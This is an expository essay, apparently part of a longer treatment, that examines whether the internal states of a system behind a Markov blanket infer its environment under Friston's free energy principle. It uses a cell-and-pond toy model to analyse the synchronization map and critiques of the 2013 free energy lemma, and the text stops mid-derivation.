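# Whether synchronized internal states behind a Markov blanket amount to inference about the world

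## The claim that internal states infer the outside world

The free energy principle is a theory of self-organizing systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed since the mid-2000s, first for the brain and later for anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Its central claim is that the internal states of such a system hold, or behave as if they held, probabilistic beliefs about the outside world and revise them roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. Friston applies this claim to brains and also to single cells, which have no nervous system.

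When a pond turns saltier, a cell living in it loses water, its membrane slackens and the salt inside it becomes more concentrated. When rain dilutes the pond, the cell swells and the changes reverse. Someone who could measure only the inside of the cell could therefore tell something about the state of the pond. But the inside and outside vary together only through the membrane, and the inside ends up wherever osmosis pushes it. The question is whether this correlation amounts to knowledge of the pond.

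In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) use the cell membrane as an intuitive picture of a boundary and give an abstract example with three variables. To illustrate that example, let the external state η be the saltiness of the pond around the cell, the blanket state b the tension of the membrane, and the internal state μ the saltiness inside the cell, each measured as a departure from its usual value in arbitrary units. All three follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions centred on zero. Higher tension goes with a fresher pond and a more dilute interior.

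### Distributions as beliefs

A probability distribution gives a weight to every value that a quantity might take. Before anyone measures anything, the distribution for the pond is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 0.75. Suppose an observer then finds the tension two units above normal. The curve for the pond moves to a centre of −1, because high tension goes with fresh water, and it narrows to a variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule prescribes this shift:

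p(η | b) = p(b | η) p(η) / p(b)

The prior, p(η), is the distribution over the pond's saltiness before the evidence. The likelihood, p(b | η), is the probability of this tension for each possible saltiness. Dividing their product by p(b), the overall probability of the tension, makes the weights add up to one and gives the posterior, p(η | b).

The formula leaves open what its probabilities mean. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, takes the probability of a state to be the share of time that a system spends in it over the long run, which is a physical fact about the system. Neuroscientists mostly read probabilities as degrees of belief, according to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), an introduction to the modelling framework that grew out of the free energy principle. The same curve centred at −1 can therefore describe how often ponds have each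 level of saltiness when the tension is 2, or how confident somebody is about the saltiness of this pond now. The free energy principle starts from long-run frequencies and ends with beliefs, so at some point it has to switch from the first reading to the second.

### The blanket and the steady state

In the toy model the inside and the pond have a correlation of one third. An observer who reads the inside alone can cut the variance of the estimate for the pond from 0.75 to about 0.67. Reading the membrane alone cuts it to 0.5, and reading both still leaves it at 0.5. Once the observer knows the tension, the inside adds nothing. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as

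p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

A set of states b is a Markov blanket if this equation holds. An observer who knows the state of the membrane can learn nothing more about the pond by also examining the inside.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr, Palacios and colleagues, 2018) uses "state" for any variable that helps to locate a system among its possible configurations, from the positions and momenta of the particles in a gas to the details of neuronal activity. The blanket consists of sensory states s, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states a, through which the inside affects the outside. Internal states do not directly drive s, and external states do not directly drive a. For a bacillus, Da Costa and colleagues suggest the membrane as the sensory part and the actin filaments of the cell's inner skeleton as the active part.

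This division concerns which states drive which, whereas the equation above concerns only statistics and can hold even when the division does not. Da Costa and colleagues give equations of motion for their three variables in which η and μ influence each other directly, and the conditional independence still holds.

Figures such as 0.75 and one third make sense only if the statistics of the cell and pond do not change over time. The steady-state density, p(η, b, μ), is the joint distribution over all the states, and it stays the same while the individual states keep changing. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, compare it to a phenotype, a recognizable pattern that persists for a while. They add that the theory takes it as an axiom that such a density exists, and usually does not address how a system reaches it.

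The steady state of a living thing must be a nonequilibrium one, sustained by a constant supply of energy, like the rolling cells that form in a heated fluid. Recordings of such systems often look different when played backwards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, review evidence of this irreversibility in brain recordings and report that its degree changes between rest, mental tasks and sleep. Anyone who describes a brain with a single density must therefore choose the period it covers.

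### Surprisal, divergence and free energy

Surprisal measures how improbable a state is and doesn't imply any feeling of surprise. It is the negative natural logarithm of the state's probability, −ln p, so a state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p:

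KL[q ‖ p] = the average, under q, of ln q − ln p

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the toy model, each internal state μ has its own bell curve q over the pond's saltiness, centred on μ with a variance of 0.5. This q is the variational density, which is treated in the theory as the internal state's belief. If the tension is 2, the posterior for the pond's saltiness is centred on −1. The divergence is then zero for an internal state at −1, whose q matches the posterior exactly, and 1 for an internal state at 0, whose q is centred one unit away.

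Variational free energy adds the two quantities together:

F(b, μ) = −ln p(b, μ) + KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

When the tension is 2, free energy is about 3.5 with the interior at −1 and about 5.5 with the interior at 0. The second value is higher partly because that combination of membrane and interior is rarer and partly because its q doesn't match the posterior. Free energy is never lower than surprisal because the divergence is never negative.

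Statisticians use F because the posterior is often too hard to compute, which makes the divergence too hard to compute as well. F, the sum of the two terms, also equals the average of −ln p(η, b, μ) under q, minus the entropy (the spread) of q, and this form does not contain the posterior. In variational inference, a statistician therefore adjusts q until F stops falling and takes the result as an approximation to the posterior. The free energy principle claims that the physics of a system with a blanket amounts to the same procedure.

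### Two senses of "belief"

A person who believes that the pond is salty thinks it is true that the pond is salty. She may be wrong, and she may give reasons for her belief or change her mind when she tastes the water. In the toy model, the cell's "belief" is a bell curve, specified by its centre and width. The cell's interior encodes this curve in the sense that anyone who knows the interior's state and the rule that assigns curves to states can write the curve down.

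In a footnote to *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) defines a Bayesian belief as a posterior or conditional probability density, "not a propositional belief". By this definition, a cell can have Bayesian beliefs without holding anything to be true. But the monograph also describes the densities that internal states encode as being *about* external states, which claims more than a bookkeeping convention.

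Writers on the brain often blur the distinction between belief as a probability density and belief in the ordinary sense. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* describes the brain as a store of beliefs, explains that Bayes' rule turns prior beliefs into posterior ones, and then identifies the posterior beliefs with what people think of as reality. This may do little harm when the subject is a human being, who already has beliefs of both kinds, but it matters a great deal for a cell, because the mathematics supplies only the probability density.

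### Where the claim comes from

Millidge and colleagues divide the history of the free energy principle into two phases. In the first, which began in 2006, Friston and his co-workers argued that a living system must keep its states within narrow bounds despite the general drift towards disorder. They proposed that a brain could do this by minimizing free energy, which is easier to evaluate than the disorder itself. They reasoned that a system that survives must minimize free energy, because it could not last otherwise.

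In 2013 Friston reversed this, partly to escape what he called its "somewhat tautological aspect". He argued that any system that exists, in the sense of having a steady state and a Markov blanket, will appear to minimize free energy and so to infer its surroundings. Blankets should be nearly inevitable wherever forces are short-range, because distant parts then affect each other only through what lies between them. His example of a blanket is the surface of a cell. He says a candle flame has none, because the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. He called the proof "heuristic" and supported it with a simulation of 128 interacting elements, in which activity inside a cluster predicted the motion of elements outside it.

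The 2013 proof assigns a distribution to internal states without constructing a map between internal and external states. That map is central to the 2019 monograph, in which Friston extends the theory to every "thing" that has a blanket. His deflationary summary there is that, at steady state, each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and anyone who knows how the two correspond can work out one from the other. Da Costa and colleagues then developed the idea for Gaussian steady states, using averages, which for a Gaussian are also the most likely values.

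### The argument in five steps

Put together, these works yield a chain of five steps:

1. A Markov blanket separates the system from its surroundings.
2. A map, σ, pairs the average internal state with the average external state for each state of the blanket.
3. Through this map, each internal state stands for a probability distribution over external states.
4. The motion of the internal states lowers variational free energy.
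5. This motion is inference about the outside, and the internal states are beliefs.

A Markov blanket requires a steady-state density in which inside and outside are conditionally independent given the blanket's states. Whether real systems meet this condition is disputed. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) found that the thin boundaries of simulated chemical spots, which grow and divide somewhat like cells, fail to screen inside from outside. Even if a blanket exists, the remaining steps of the argument still need to be established because, as Pearson notes, a blanket is necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading.

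Every membrane tension b has an average interior, μ̄(b), and an average pond, η̄(b). A function σ such that σ(μ̄(b)) = η̄(b) exists only if tensions with the same average interior also have the same average pond. Otherwise, σ would have to map one average interior to two different average ponds. The toy model meets this condition, and its σ is as simple as possible, mapping an average interior of −1 to an average pond of −1.

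σ gives a single value, but a distribution also needs a width. Da Costa and colleagues take the width from the true posterior, which is why every q in the cell example has a variance of 0.5. Moving from values to distributions also requires a reason to attribute the distribution to the system and not just to the theorist who assigned it. In Friston's 2013 proof, the variational density is "arbitrary", and he says that the dynamics of internal states can count as a descent on free energy "if one interprets internal states as" encoding such a density.

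The claim that free energy falls needs equations of motion, because a steady-state density fixes how often each state occurs but is compatible with many different motions. In these equations, one part of the flow carries the system towards more probable states, while random fluctuations scatter it again. Another part, the solenoidal flow, circulates along lines of equal probability and leaves the density unchanged. Friston compares the combined course to a winding mountain path. A proof has to show that the net effect on the internal states is to lower free energy, and specify whether this holds for the cell's state at a given moment or only for an average over many such moments.

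The final step depends on what counts as inference, which mathematics alone cannot settle. A permissive standard requires only that a system's states parametrize distributions that match the posterior. A stricter standard might require that the system itself use the evidence to get from a prior to a posterior. In 2019, Friston asked whether every random system with a blanket is a "little statistician". A human statistician chooses a model and the form her beliefs will take, then minimizes free energy. The internal states of a blanketed system make no such choices, represent no model and compare no hypotheses, and Friston concludes that the system will look "as if" it performs Bayesian inference. Da Costa and colleagues likewise write that internal states "appear to infer" external ones. A defender of the full claim has to explain whether "as if" marks a modest but real kind of inference or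 a convenient way of describing physics. If the inference is real, the defender also has to explain whether the states have representational content, so that a cell could be wrong about its pond.

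## How the synchronization map is built and when it exists

The synchronization map σ takes the average internal state for each blanket state to the average external state for that same blanket state. Only some systems with a Markov blanket have such a function, and ordinary algebra determines whether a given system does.

### Two averages and an inversion

The toy model of the cell and its pond is based on an example precision matrix from Da Costa and colleagues. A precision matrix is the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances.

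| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each diagonal entry is one divided by the variance that a variable still has once an observer knows all the others. A zero off the diagonal marks two variables that are independent given the rest, so the zeros in the corners are the Markov blanket. The same numbers give the surprisal of any combination of pond, membrane and interior:

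−ln p(η, b, μ) = η² + b² + μ² + ηb + bμ + constant

Now hold the tension b fixed. Only η² + ηb depends on the pond, and this equals (η + b/2)² minus a term without η. That is the surprisal of a bell curve centred on −b/2 with a variance of 1/2. The interior enters the formula in exactly the same way, so

η̄(b) = −b/2 and μ̄(b) = −b/2.

Both functions start from the membrane, so getting from the inside to the outside requires inverting the function for the interior. An average interior of μ corresponds to a tension of −2μ, and the average pond at that tension is −(−2μ)/2 = μ, so σ(μ) = μ.

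With several variables on each side, matrices take the place of the numbers:

η̄(b) = Σ(η,b) Σ(b)⁻¹ b

μ̄(b) = Σ(μ,b) Σ(b)⁻¹ b

σ(μ) = Σ(η,b) Σ(μ,b)⁻ μ

Here Σ(b) holds the variances and covariances of the blanket variables, and Σ(η,b) and Σ(μ,b) hold their covariances with the outside and the inside. The bare minus sign in the last line stands for the pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix and equals the true inverse when there is one. For single variables, σ is the ratio of two covariances, which in the toy model is −0.5 divided by −0.5, or 1. This differs from the best guess about the pond based on one actual reading of the interior, which would be μ/3.

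These formulas don't include time, so shuffling the order of a year's records of a cell and its pond would not change the σ computed from them. Da Costa and colleagues find the same kind of match between internal and external states whether they draw independent samples or follow a simulated system along its trajectory. The map pairs average internal states with average external states, but it doesn't describe how the cell moves from one internal state to the next.

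### A blanket without a map

The inversion is the delicate part of the construction, because several blanket states may share one average interior. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with vision. The pathways from the eye compress the signal from the photoreceptors, so many different impressions on the retina lead to the same activity in the visual cortex. This does no harm to σ as long as the impressions that the cortex fails to distinguish go with the same average scene. The toy model meets the same condition, and their existence lemma puts it in general form: σ exists if and only if, for any two blanket states b and b′,

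μ̄(b) = μ̄(b′) implies η̄(b) = η̄(b′).

For Gaussian systems one can check this from the matrix. Both averages are linear in b, so two blanket states share an average interior exactly when the difference between them has no effect on it. The set of all such differences is the kernel of the linear map from blanket to interior. Every change in the blanket that leaves the average interior where it was must also leave the average exterior where it was:

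ker Π(μ,b) ⊂ ker Π(η,b)

Π(μ,b) and Π(η,b) are the blocks of the precision matrix that join the blanket to the inside and to the outside.

If the inside, the blanket and the outside each consist of a single variable, the condition holds whenever Π(μ,b) is not zero, however small. Suppose the entry that ties the interior of the cell to its membrane is 0.1 instead of 1. The average interior then moves only slightly with the tension, and σ(μ) = 10μ. The map is as exact as before, although the correlation between pond and interior has dropped from one third to about 0.03. The condition also holds trivially if both entries are zero, because the two averages then stay at zero and σ maps zero to zero.

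Da Costa and colleagues simulated one case where the condition holds and one where it fails. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian distribution with one internal, one blanket and one external variable, sorted the samples into bins by blanket state, and averaged the internal and external states within each bin. Then they applied σ to the internal averages and compared the results with the external averages. The two agreed in the first case and disagreed in the second. But in a system this small, the condition fails only if the internal state is uncorrelated with the blanket. It is then uncorrelated with the external state too, so nobody would expect it to encode anything.

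A more instructive failure requires a blanket with two variables. In this example, the cell's membrane has an outer layer under tension b₁ and an inner layer under tension b₂. The precision matrix again has 2s on the diagonal and 1s in the entries next to it, so the four variables form a chain.

| | η | b₁ | b₂ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
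| μ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The entry for η and μ is zero, so the two layers together are a Markov blanket. The same algebra as before gives

η̄(b) = −b₁/2 and μ̄(b) = −b₂/2.

The average pond depends only on the outer layer, and the average interior depends only on the inner layer. If both tensions are zero, both averages are zero. If the outer tension rises to 2 while the inner one stays at zero, the average interior is still zero but the average pond is −1. A function σ from the average interior to the average pond would have to map zero to both zero and −1, so no such function exists.

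The interior is still correlated with the pond in this example, because the tensions of the two layers are correlated. The correlation between η and μ is −1/4, far stronger than the 0.03 in the weakly tied cell, which does have a map. The existence of σ is therefore a poor guide to how much one can learn about the outside from the inside.

The chain also tests an argument in Friston's 2019 monograph. He works with conditional modes, the most likely internal and external states for a given blanket state, and holds that a smooth map between them is "assured" because every blanket state has a unique pair. The two-layered cell satisfies this premise, since each state of the membrane has exactly one pair, (−b₁/2, −b₂/2). But as the tensions vary, the pairs cover the whole plane, so neither coordinate is a function of the other. Uniqueness gives one function from the blanket state to the internal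 mode and another from the blanket state to the external mode, but it does not guarantee that the blanket state can be recovered from the internal mode.

Friston assumes in a footnote that internal states outnumber blanket states, which would exclude the chain, because it has one internal variable and two blanket variables. However, the proof gives the blanket as the only reason the map exists, and the assumption about numbers is less well justified than it appears.

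### Counting variables

Da Costa and colleagues show that σ exists with probability 1 if the couplings between inside and blanket are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. "Random" means that the entries of Π(μ,b) come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. With two variables on each side, a change in the blanket can leave the average interior unmoved only if one row of Π(μ,b) is an exact multiple of the other, which has probability zero under a random draw. If there are fewer internal variables than blanket variables, some change in the blanket always leaves the average interior unmoved. When the couplings to the outside are random as well, that change almost surely moves the average exterior, in which case σ does not exist.

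It's easy to build systems where comparing the number of internal and blanket variables gives the wrong answer. In the longer chain η, b₁, b₂, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, the interior has three variables and the blanket has two. But the internal averages are −3/4, 1/2 and −1/4 times b₂. None of them depends on b₁, so there is still no map. If we instead keep a single internal variable and attach the pond η to b₂ rather than b₁, the internal and external averages are both −b₂/2. Then σ(μ) = μ, even though the blanket has two variables and the interior has only one.

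The probability-1 result is reassuring only to the extent that real couplings resemble random draws. The theory itself assumes that one block of the precision matrix, Π(η,μ), is exactly zero, because otherwise there would be no blanket. If that block were also drawn from a continuous distribution, blankets would have probability zero. There could be a physical reason why inside and outside are uncoupled, and Friston argued in 2013 that short-range forces make blankets nearly inevitable. But short-range forces also favour layered arrangements like the two-layered membrane, where the interior touches only the nearest part of the blanket. The forces that create a blanket may therefore also create zeros that prevent the map from existing.

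### A map without a blanket

In linear systems, the synchronization map σ can also exist without a Markov blanket. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examined the theory's assumptions in linear systems with random fluctuations and weak couplings. They observe that σ requires only that certain blocks of the covariance matrix be invertible, whether or not internal and external states are independent given b. They note that writers on the free energy principle nonetheless often present σ as a consequence of the Markov blanket.

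One can see this by replacing the two corner zeros in the cell's precision matrix with ones. Pond and interior are now directly linked, and an observer who knows the tension still finds a correlation of −1/2 between them. The membrane has stopped being a Markov blanket. The averages become

η̄(b) = −b/3 and μ̄(b) = −b/3,

and σ(μ) = μ, exactly as before.

The proof by Da Costa and colleagues supports this, because they use the blanket only to restate the kernel condition in terms of the precision matrix. The covariance version of the condition doesn't need the blanket. The two groups derived the formula for σ independently and acknowledge each other in footnotes, so the theory's defenders and critics agree on this algebra.

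The blanket does give a reason to care about the average given b. With a blanket in place, p(η | b) is the best prediction of the pond that anyone could make from all of the cell's states. Setting the corner entries to one removes the blanket. The pond's variance is then 2/3 given the tension alone, and 1/2 given both the tension and the interior, so a q that matched p(η | b) would contain less information about the pond than the cell's states jointly provide.

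Aguilera and colleagues note that, without a blanket, any variable can potentially mediate a synchronization map. For example, if a warm day raises the average saltiness of the pond by twice as much as that of the interior, the map through air temperature is σ(μ) = 2μ, while the map through the membrane is σ(μ) = μ. The two maps therefore assign different pond saltiness to the same interior state.

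A system may have several Markov blankets, so requiring a blanket does not single out the right go-between. In the two-layered cell, either layer alone separates pond from interior. If one counts the outer layer as part of the outside and takes b₂ as the blanket, the average pond is b₂/3 and the average interior is −b₂/2, which gives the map σ(μ) = −2μ/3. If one counts the inner layer as part of the inside and takes b₁ as the blanket, the saltiness μ corresponds to a pond of −3μ/2. If the blanket includes both layers, there is no map. Although the physics is the same in all three cases, an interior one unit saltier than normal encodes a pond of −0.67, a pond of −1.5 or no particular pond, depending on where the theorist draws the boundary.

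None of this refutes the free energy principle, which needs the blanket for other steps. Aguilera and colleagues regard the existence of σ as one of the less troublesome assumptions, because it holds in a broad class of linear systems. But if σ can exist with or without a blanket, its existence cannot distinguish a self-maintaining thing from an arbitrary pair of correlated quantities.

### Nonlinear systems

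Cells and brains are not linear, and their steady states are unlikely to be Gaussian. The general form of the existence lemma still holds for them, since it only defines a function, but counting variables no longer assures us that the map exists.

A cell's interior could respond in the same way to a slack membrane and a taut one, so that μ̄(b) = b², while the pond still follows η̄(b) = −b/2. Tensions of 1 and −1 would then produce the same average interior but average ponds of −0.5 and 0.5. No function σ could map the average interior to the average pond, even though each side has one variable and the coupling is strong. In the linear case, this kind of failure depends on an exact proportion or an exact zero, so a slight change to the couplings would remove it. Here, a slight change to the curve b² only shifts its lowest point, and tensions on either side of that point still produce the same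 average interior.

The average external state can also differ from the most likely one. Suppose the membrane tightens whenever the pond departs from its normal saltiness in either direction. A given tension then goes with a salty pond or an equally fresh one, with equal probability. The average departure from normal saltiness is zero at every tension, so σ exists and maps every average internal state to zero. It carries no information about the pond, and the pond may hardly ever be at zero when the membrane is taut. The two modes are tied, so there is no unique pair of the kind Friston's proof requires. If one peak is slightly more likely and the other overtakes it as the tension rises, the most likely state of the pond jumps between them. A map through that point cannot be smooth, and the proof needs a smooth map to relate the motion of the two sides.

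Da Costa and colleagues write that their treatment "extends easily" to steady states that are not Gaussian. They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces a density with the Gaussian that best fits it near one of its peaks. The Gaussian formulas then give a σ that maps the average interior to an approximation of the average exterior. This is reasonable when the density has one dominant peak. If two peaks have similar heights, the approximation around each gives its own σ, and the theorist has to choose between them. Da Costa and colleagues also mention fitting a map to data, as Friston did in his particle simulation, but a curve can always be fitted, even when no exact function exists.

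For the general case, Friston suggests describing each variable by its velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change as well as its value. He thinks this makes the Gaussian assumption easier to defend and lets him appeal to Takens' embedding theorem, a result about reconstructing the state of a dynamical system from successive measurements. The idea is promising because a membrane's tension can be the same on two occasions but changing at different rates, and that difference could distinguish ponds that produce the same tension. But he mentions the theorem without developing the argument, and the monograph's proof of the map still relies on the unique pair of modes.

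In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) says he now considers blankets over whole trajectories the proper way to define the boundary of a thing. He reports a conjecture that in systems with enough variables and enough nonlinearity, a blanket over trajectories implies a blanket over momentary states. Partial demonstrations support it, and Da Costa says it always holds for a class of systems whose random fluctuations are correlated over time. If the conjecture is true in general, it makes blankets easier to find in realistic systems. But that would not settle whether σ exists, as the two-layered cell shows. One must still check that blanket states that go with different exteriors also go with different interiors.

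### Choices that the map leaves open

When the existence condition fails, the pseudo-inverse still returns an answer. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a "partly degenerate" representation. They give two expressions for σ, one in covariances and one in precisions, which agree whenever the condition holds. But in the two-layered cell, the covariance formula gives σ(μ) = −12μ/13, while the precision formula gives σ(μ) = 0. Neither is the best linear prediction of the average pond from the average interior, which is −2μ/3.

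The formulas disagree because an average interior of 1 fixes the inner tension at −2 but leaves the outer tension free. Each formula uses a different value for the outer tension, and none of these values comes from the cell. When the existence condition holds, the possible blanket states all have the same average exterior, so any of them gives the same answer.

Even then, σ is fixed only for interiors that occur as averages. Suppose the cell contains two salts whose concentrations, μ₁ and μ₂, depend on the tension in the same way. Both have an average of −b/2, so the average interiors are pairs of equal numbers, and σ takes the pair (m, m) to m. At a given moment, though, the actual concentrations may be 1 and 0. The pseudo-inverse takes their mean and assigns the pond a value of 0.5, while a rule that uses only the first salt assigns it a value of 1, even though the two rules agree on every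 average interior.

Da Costa and colleagues define σ on average internal states but then attach a distribution q to every internal state, which requires a rule assigning each internal state to one of the averages. Friston adds the assumption that such a function exists. The rule is needed whenever there are more internal variables than blanket variables, which is also when random couplings guarantee that σ exists.

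The map doesn't fix the width of q either. The variance of 1/2, borrowed from the true posterior, is the same for every interior state, so no feature of the cell varies with it. It also doesn't depend on the spread of the interior. If one doubles the precision of μ from 2 to 4, the interior's variance given the tension falls to 1/4 and σ becomes 2μ, but q keeps its variance of 1/2. One could stipulate a variance of 0.1 or 5 without changing the cell, the pond or the map between them, though q would then no longer match the posterior. The theorist, who already knows the posterior, chooses 1/2 to make q match it.

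Friston sets the width of q by the curvature of the surprisal at the mapped external state. He concedes that this curvature is "unknown" to the internal states and that they do not represent it. This may seem minor in a Gaussian system, where the posterior has the same width for every blanket state. In a nonlinear system, the posterior can be narrow for some blanket states and wide for others, and internal states that encoded the whole posterior would have to encode that difference too. The map would then exist only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also had the same posterior in every respect, including its variance.

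### The map in reverse

In the toy model, σ takes every number to itself, so its inverse does too. A pond at −1 corresponds to an average interior of −1, and we can assign each state of the pond a bell curve over the cell's interior with a variance of 1/2. The same construction that makes the cell's states encode beliefs about the pond therefore makes the pond's states encode beliefs about the cell.

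Aguilera and colleagues list this reversibility, in the form of an invertible gradient of σ, among the assumptions the theory requires, because the derivation of free energy minimization uses it to convert the motion of the most likely external state back into motion of the internal state. For linear systems, their conditions for a two-way map are that the relevant covariance blocks are invertible and that there are at least as many internal variables, and at least as many external variables, as blanket variables. The world around a cell presumably has far more variables than its membrane, so if couplings are random, the map from the outside to the inside is more likely to exist than the reverse.

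Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states doesn't break the symmetry. The membrane states through which the cell acts on the pond play the sensory role for the pond. Swapping inside with outside and sensory with active leaves the rules about which states may drive which unchanged. Da Costa and colleagues introduce a direction when they read the steady-state density as a model in which external states are causes and blanket and internal states are consequences. The density is a joint distribution and would support the opposite reading equally well. Anyone who credits the cell with beliefs about the pond but denies the pond beliefs about the cell has to base the difference on something other than σ.

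## From the map to free energy minimization

The map σ compares averages and leaves out time, so it cannot show that a cell revises a belief when its membrane tightens. The theory connects motion with belief through the free energy lemma, which Friston published in 2013. According to the lemma, the internal and active states of any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket move down the slope of a variational free energy. According to the proof, the beliefs attached to the internal states must also equal the posterior. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) worked through the argument and concluded that it fails. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) replied that the lemma concerns average internal states, which the 2013 paper had not made clear.

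### The lemma of 2013

Every state changes through a systematic flow, f, and random fluctuations. At steady state one can write the flow as

f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(x)

Here x stands for all the states (η, s, a, μ), and the gradient ∇ ln p points in the direction where the log probability rises fastest. The matrix Γ gives the strength of the fluctuations and moves the system towards more probable states. The matrix Q produces the solenoidal flow. Biehl and colleagues note that this form assumes memoryless Gaussian fluctuations and constant matrices, which nonlinear systems need not have.

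In the toy model, if Γ is 1 for every variable, Q is zero and the membrane is undivided, the flow of the interior is −(2μ + b). The interior's saltiness therefore moves toward −b/2 from above or below.

Friston points out something curious about the general formula. The flow of internal and active states does not depend on external states, yet it climbs a density that includes them. He writes that these states "behave as if they know where they are in the space of external states". To resolve the puzzle, he averages both sides over the external states. This leaves the flow as it was, because the flow doesn't depend on them, and it replaces the full density with the density of the system's own states:

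f_μ = (Γ + Q)_μμ ∇_μ ln p(s, a, μ)

f_a = (Γ + Q)_aa ∇_a ln p(s, a, μ)

The subscripts mark the parts of the matrices and gradient that belong to internal or active states. So far the argument describes a system that tends towards its more probable states, without attributing beliefs to it.

Friston then introduces a variational density, q(η | μ), and defines

F(s, a, μ) = −ln p(s, a, μ) + KL[q(η | μ) ‖ p(η | s, a, μ)]

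The lemma holds that for any such system there is a free energy of this kind that describes the same motion:

f_μ = −(Γ + Q)_μμ ∇_μ F

f_a = −(Γ + Q)_aa ∇_a F

The two pairs of equations differ only by the KL divergence. Both pairs can be true only if the divergence has no slope in the directions of μ and a, unless the matrices happen to cancel its slope. Friston infers that the divergence is therefore at its minimum, and that q therefore equals the posterior. He concludes that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

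The toy model shows how much the lemma demands. Its q is a bell curve centred on μ with a variance of 0.5, and the divergence from the posterior is (μ + b/2)². The surprisal of membrane and interior is (μ + b/2)² + b²/2, apart from a constant. Free energy is the sum,

F(b, μ) = 2(μ + b/2)² + b²/2 + constant

The slope of the free energy in μ is exactly twice that of the surprisal. The interior moves down the free energy, but at half the speed that the lemma's equation gives. The lemma therefore fails for this q, though it might hold for another.

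### Why a suitable q need not exist

The proof in the 2013 paper never constructs q. Biehl and colleagues observe that it only describes what would follow if a suitable q existed. They accept Friston's statement that q depends only on internal states and look for systems in which no such density is suitable.

Active states cause the trouble. When a changes and μ stays the same, q stays the same as well. The divergence between q and the posterior can then remain constant only if the posterior also ignores a. In linear systems, the lemma therefore requires that active states carry no information about the outside beyond what the sensory states already provide. Biehl and colleagues give a system with four variables that violates this. Apart from fluctuations of equal strength in each variable, its motion is

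dη/dt = −η + a/2,  ds/dt = −s,  da/dt = −a,  dμ/dt = −μ

Suppose a is the activity of a pump that moves salt into the pond. The posterior for the pond is centred on a/4, so it shifts whenever the pump speeds up or slows down, and no q that depends on μ alone can shift with it. The requirement this example violates applies to every linear system that meets Friston's equations. That includes less artificial-looking systems whose internal states control the pump, whereas the sensory and internal states here have no effect on anything.

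Those equations also leave out solenoidal flow between different groups of states, such as internal and active ones. Biehl and colleagues show that a system can satisfy every condition on the blanket and still have such flow. The lemma still fails when the missing terms are put back. In their example, the equation for the active state then requires the centre of q to fall as μ rises, while the equation for the internal state requires it to rise. Describing each variable by its velocity and higher rates of change doesn't help either, because one can translate any of these counterexamples into that form.

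Even when the posterior ignores the active states, the lemma leaves very little room for belief. In the toy model, let q be any distribution with centre m, variance v and entropy H, all of which may depend on μ. Its divergence from the posterior is

KL = (m + b/2)² + v − H + constant

The square contains the product m·b. If m changed with the interior, the slope of the divergence in μ would contain a term proportional to b that nothing else in the formula could cancel at every tension. The slope can therefore vanish for all b only if m is the same for every interior. The equations that Biehl and colleagues derive for linear systems impose the same restriction whenever the posterior varies with the sensory states. Only beliefs whose centre never moves satisfy the lemma exactly, so a cell with such a belief would expect the same pond after heavy rain as after a drought.

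### A flat divergence can be large

Biehl and colleagues use a fixed belief of this sort to show that q can be arbitrarily far from the posterior. Their system is a chain in which η is linked to s, s to a, and a to μ. Each variable relaxes towards half the sum of its neighbours, and there is no solenoidal flow. The posterior for η is a bell curve centred on s/2 with a variance of 1. For q they choose a bell curve with the same variance and a fixed centre m, which gives

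KL = ½(m − s/2)²

Neither a nor μ appears in this formula, so the slope with respect to each is zero and the lemma's equations hold. But if m is 10 and s is 0, the divergence is 50, and it grows without limit as m increases. The lemma gives no reason to choose one value of m over another. Setting m to zero gives the lowest average divergence, about 0.3, but a sufficiently extreme sensory state can still make the divergence arbitrarily large.

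The error in the proof is the step from a zero slope to a minimum. A zero slope at a single point may mark a minimum, but here the slope has to be zero at every value of a and μ, so the divergence is constant in those directions and need not be zero. Even a real minimum would not guarantee zero divergence, because if q must be a bell curve and the posterior has two peaks, the best q still differs from the posterior. Friston's formula at this step correctly shows that equal densities imply a zero slope, but the conclusion depends on the converse.

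This objection is more serious than the previous one. A defender could answer the pump example by narrowing the class of systems, but the lemma's equations hold for the chain, and the Bayesian conclusion still doesn't follow from them.

### Letting q depend on the blanket

Friston may have meant q to depend on the blanket as well and left this out of the notation, as statisticians often do with the data. Biehl and colleagues consider this reading and explain why the convention does not carry over. The data stay fixed while a statistician adjusts q, but a cell's membrane keeps changing, partly because the interior acts on it.

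If q may depend on s and a, the lemma becomes very easy to prove. Set

q(η | s, a, μ) = p(η | s, a, μ)

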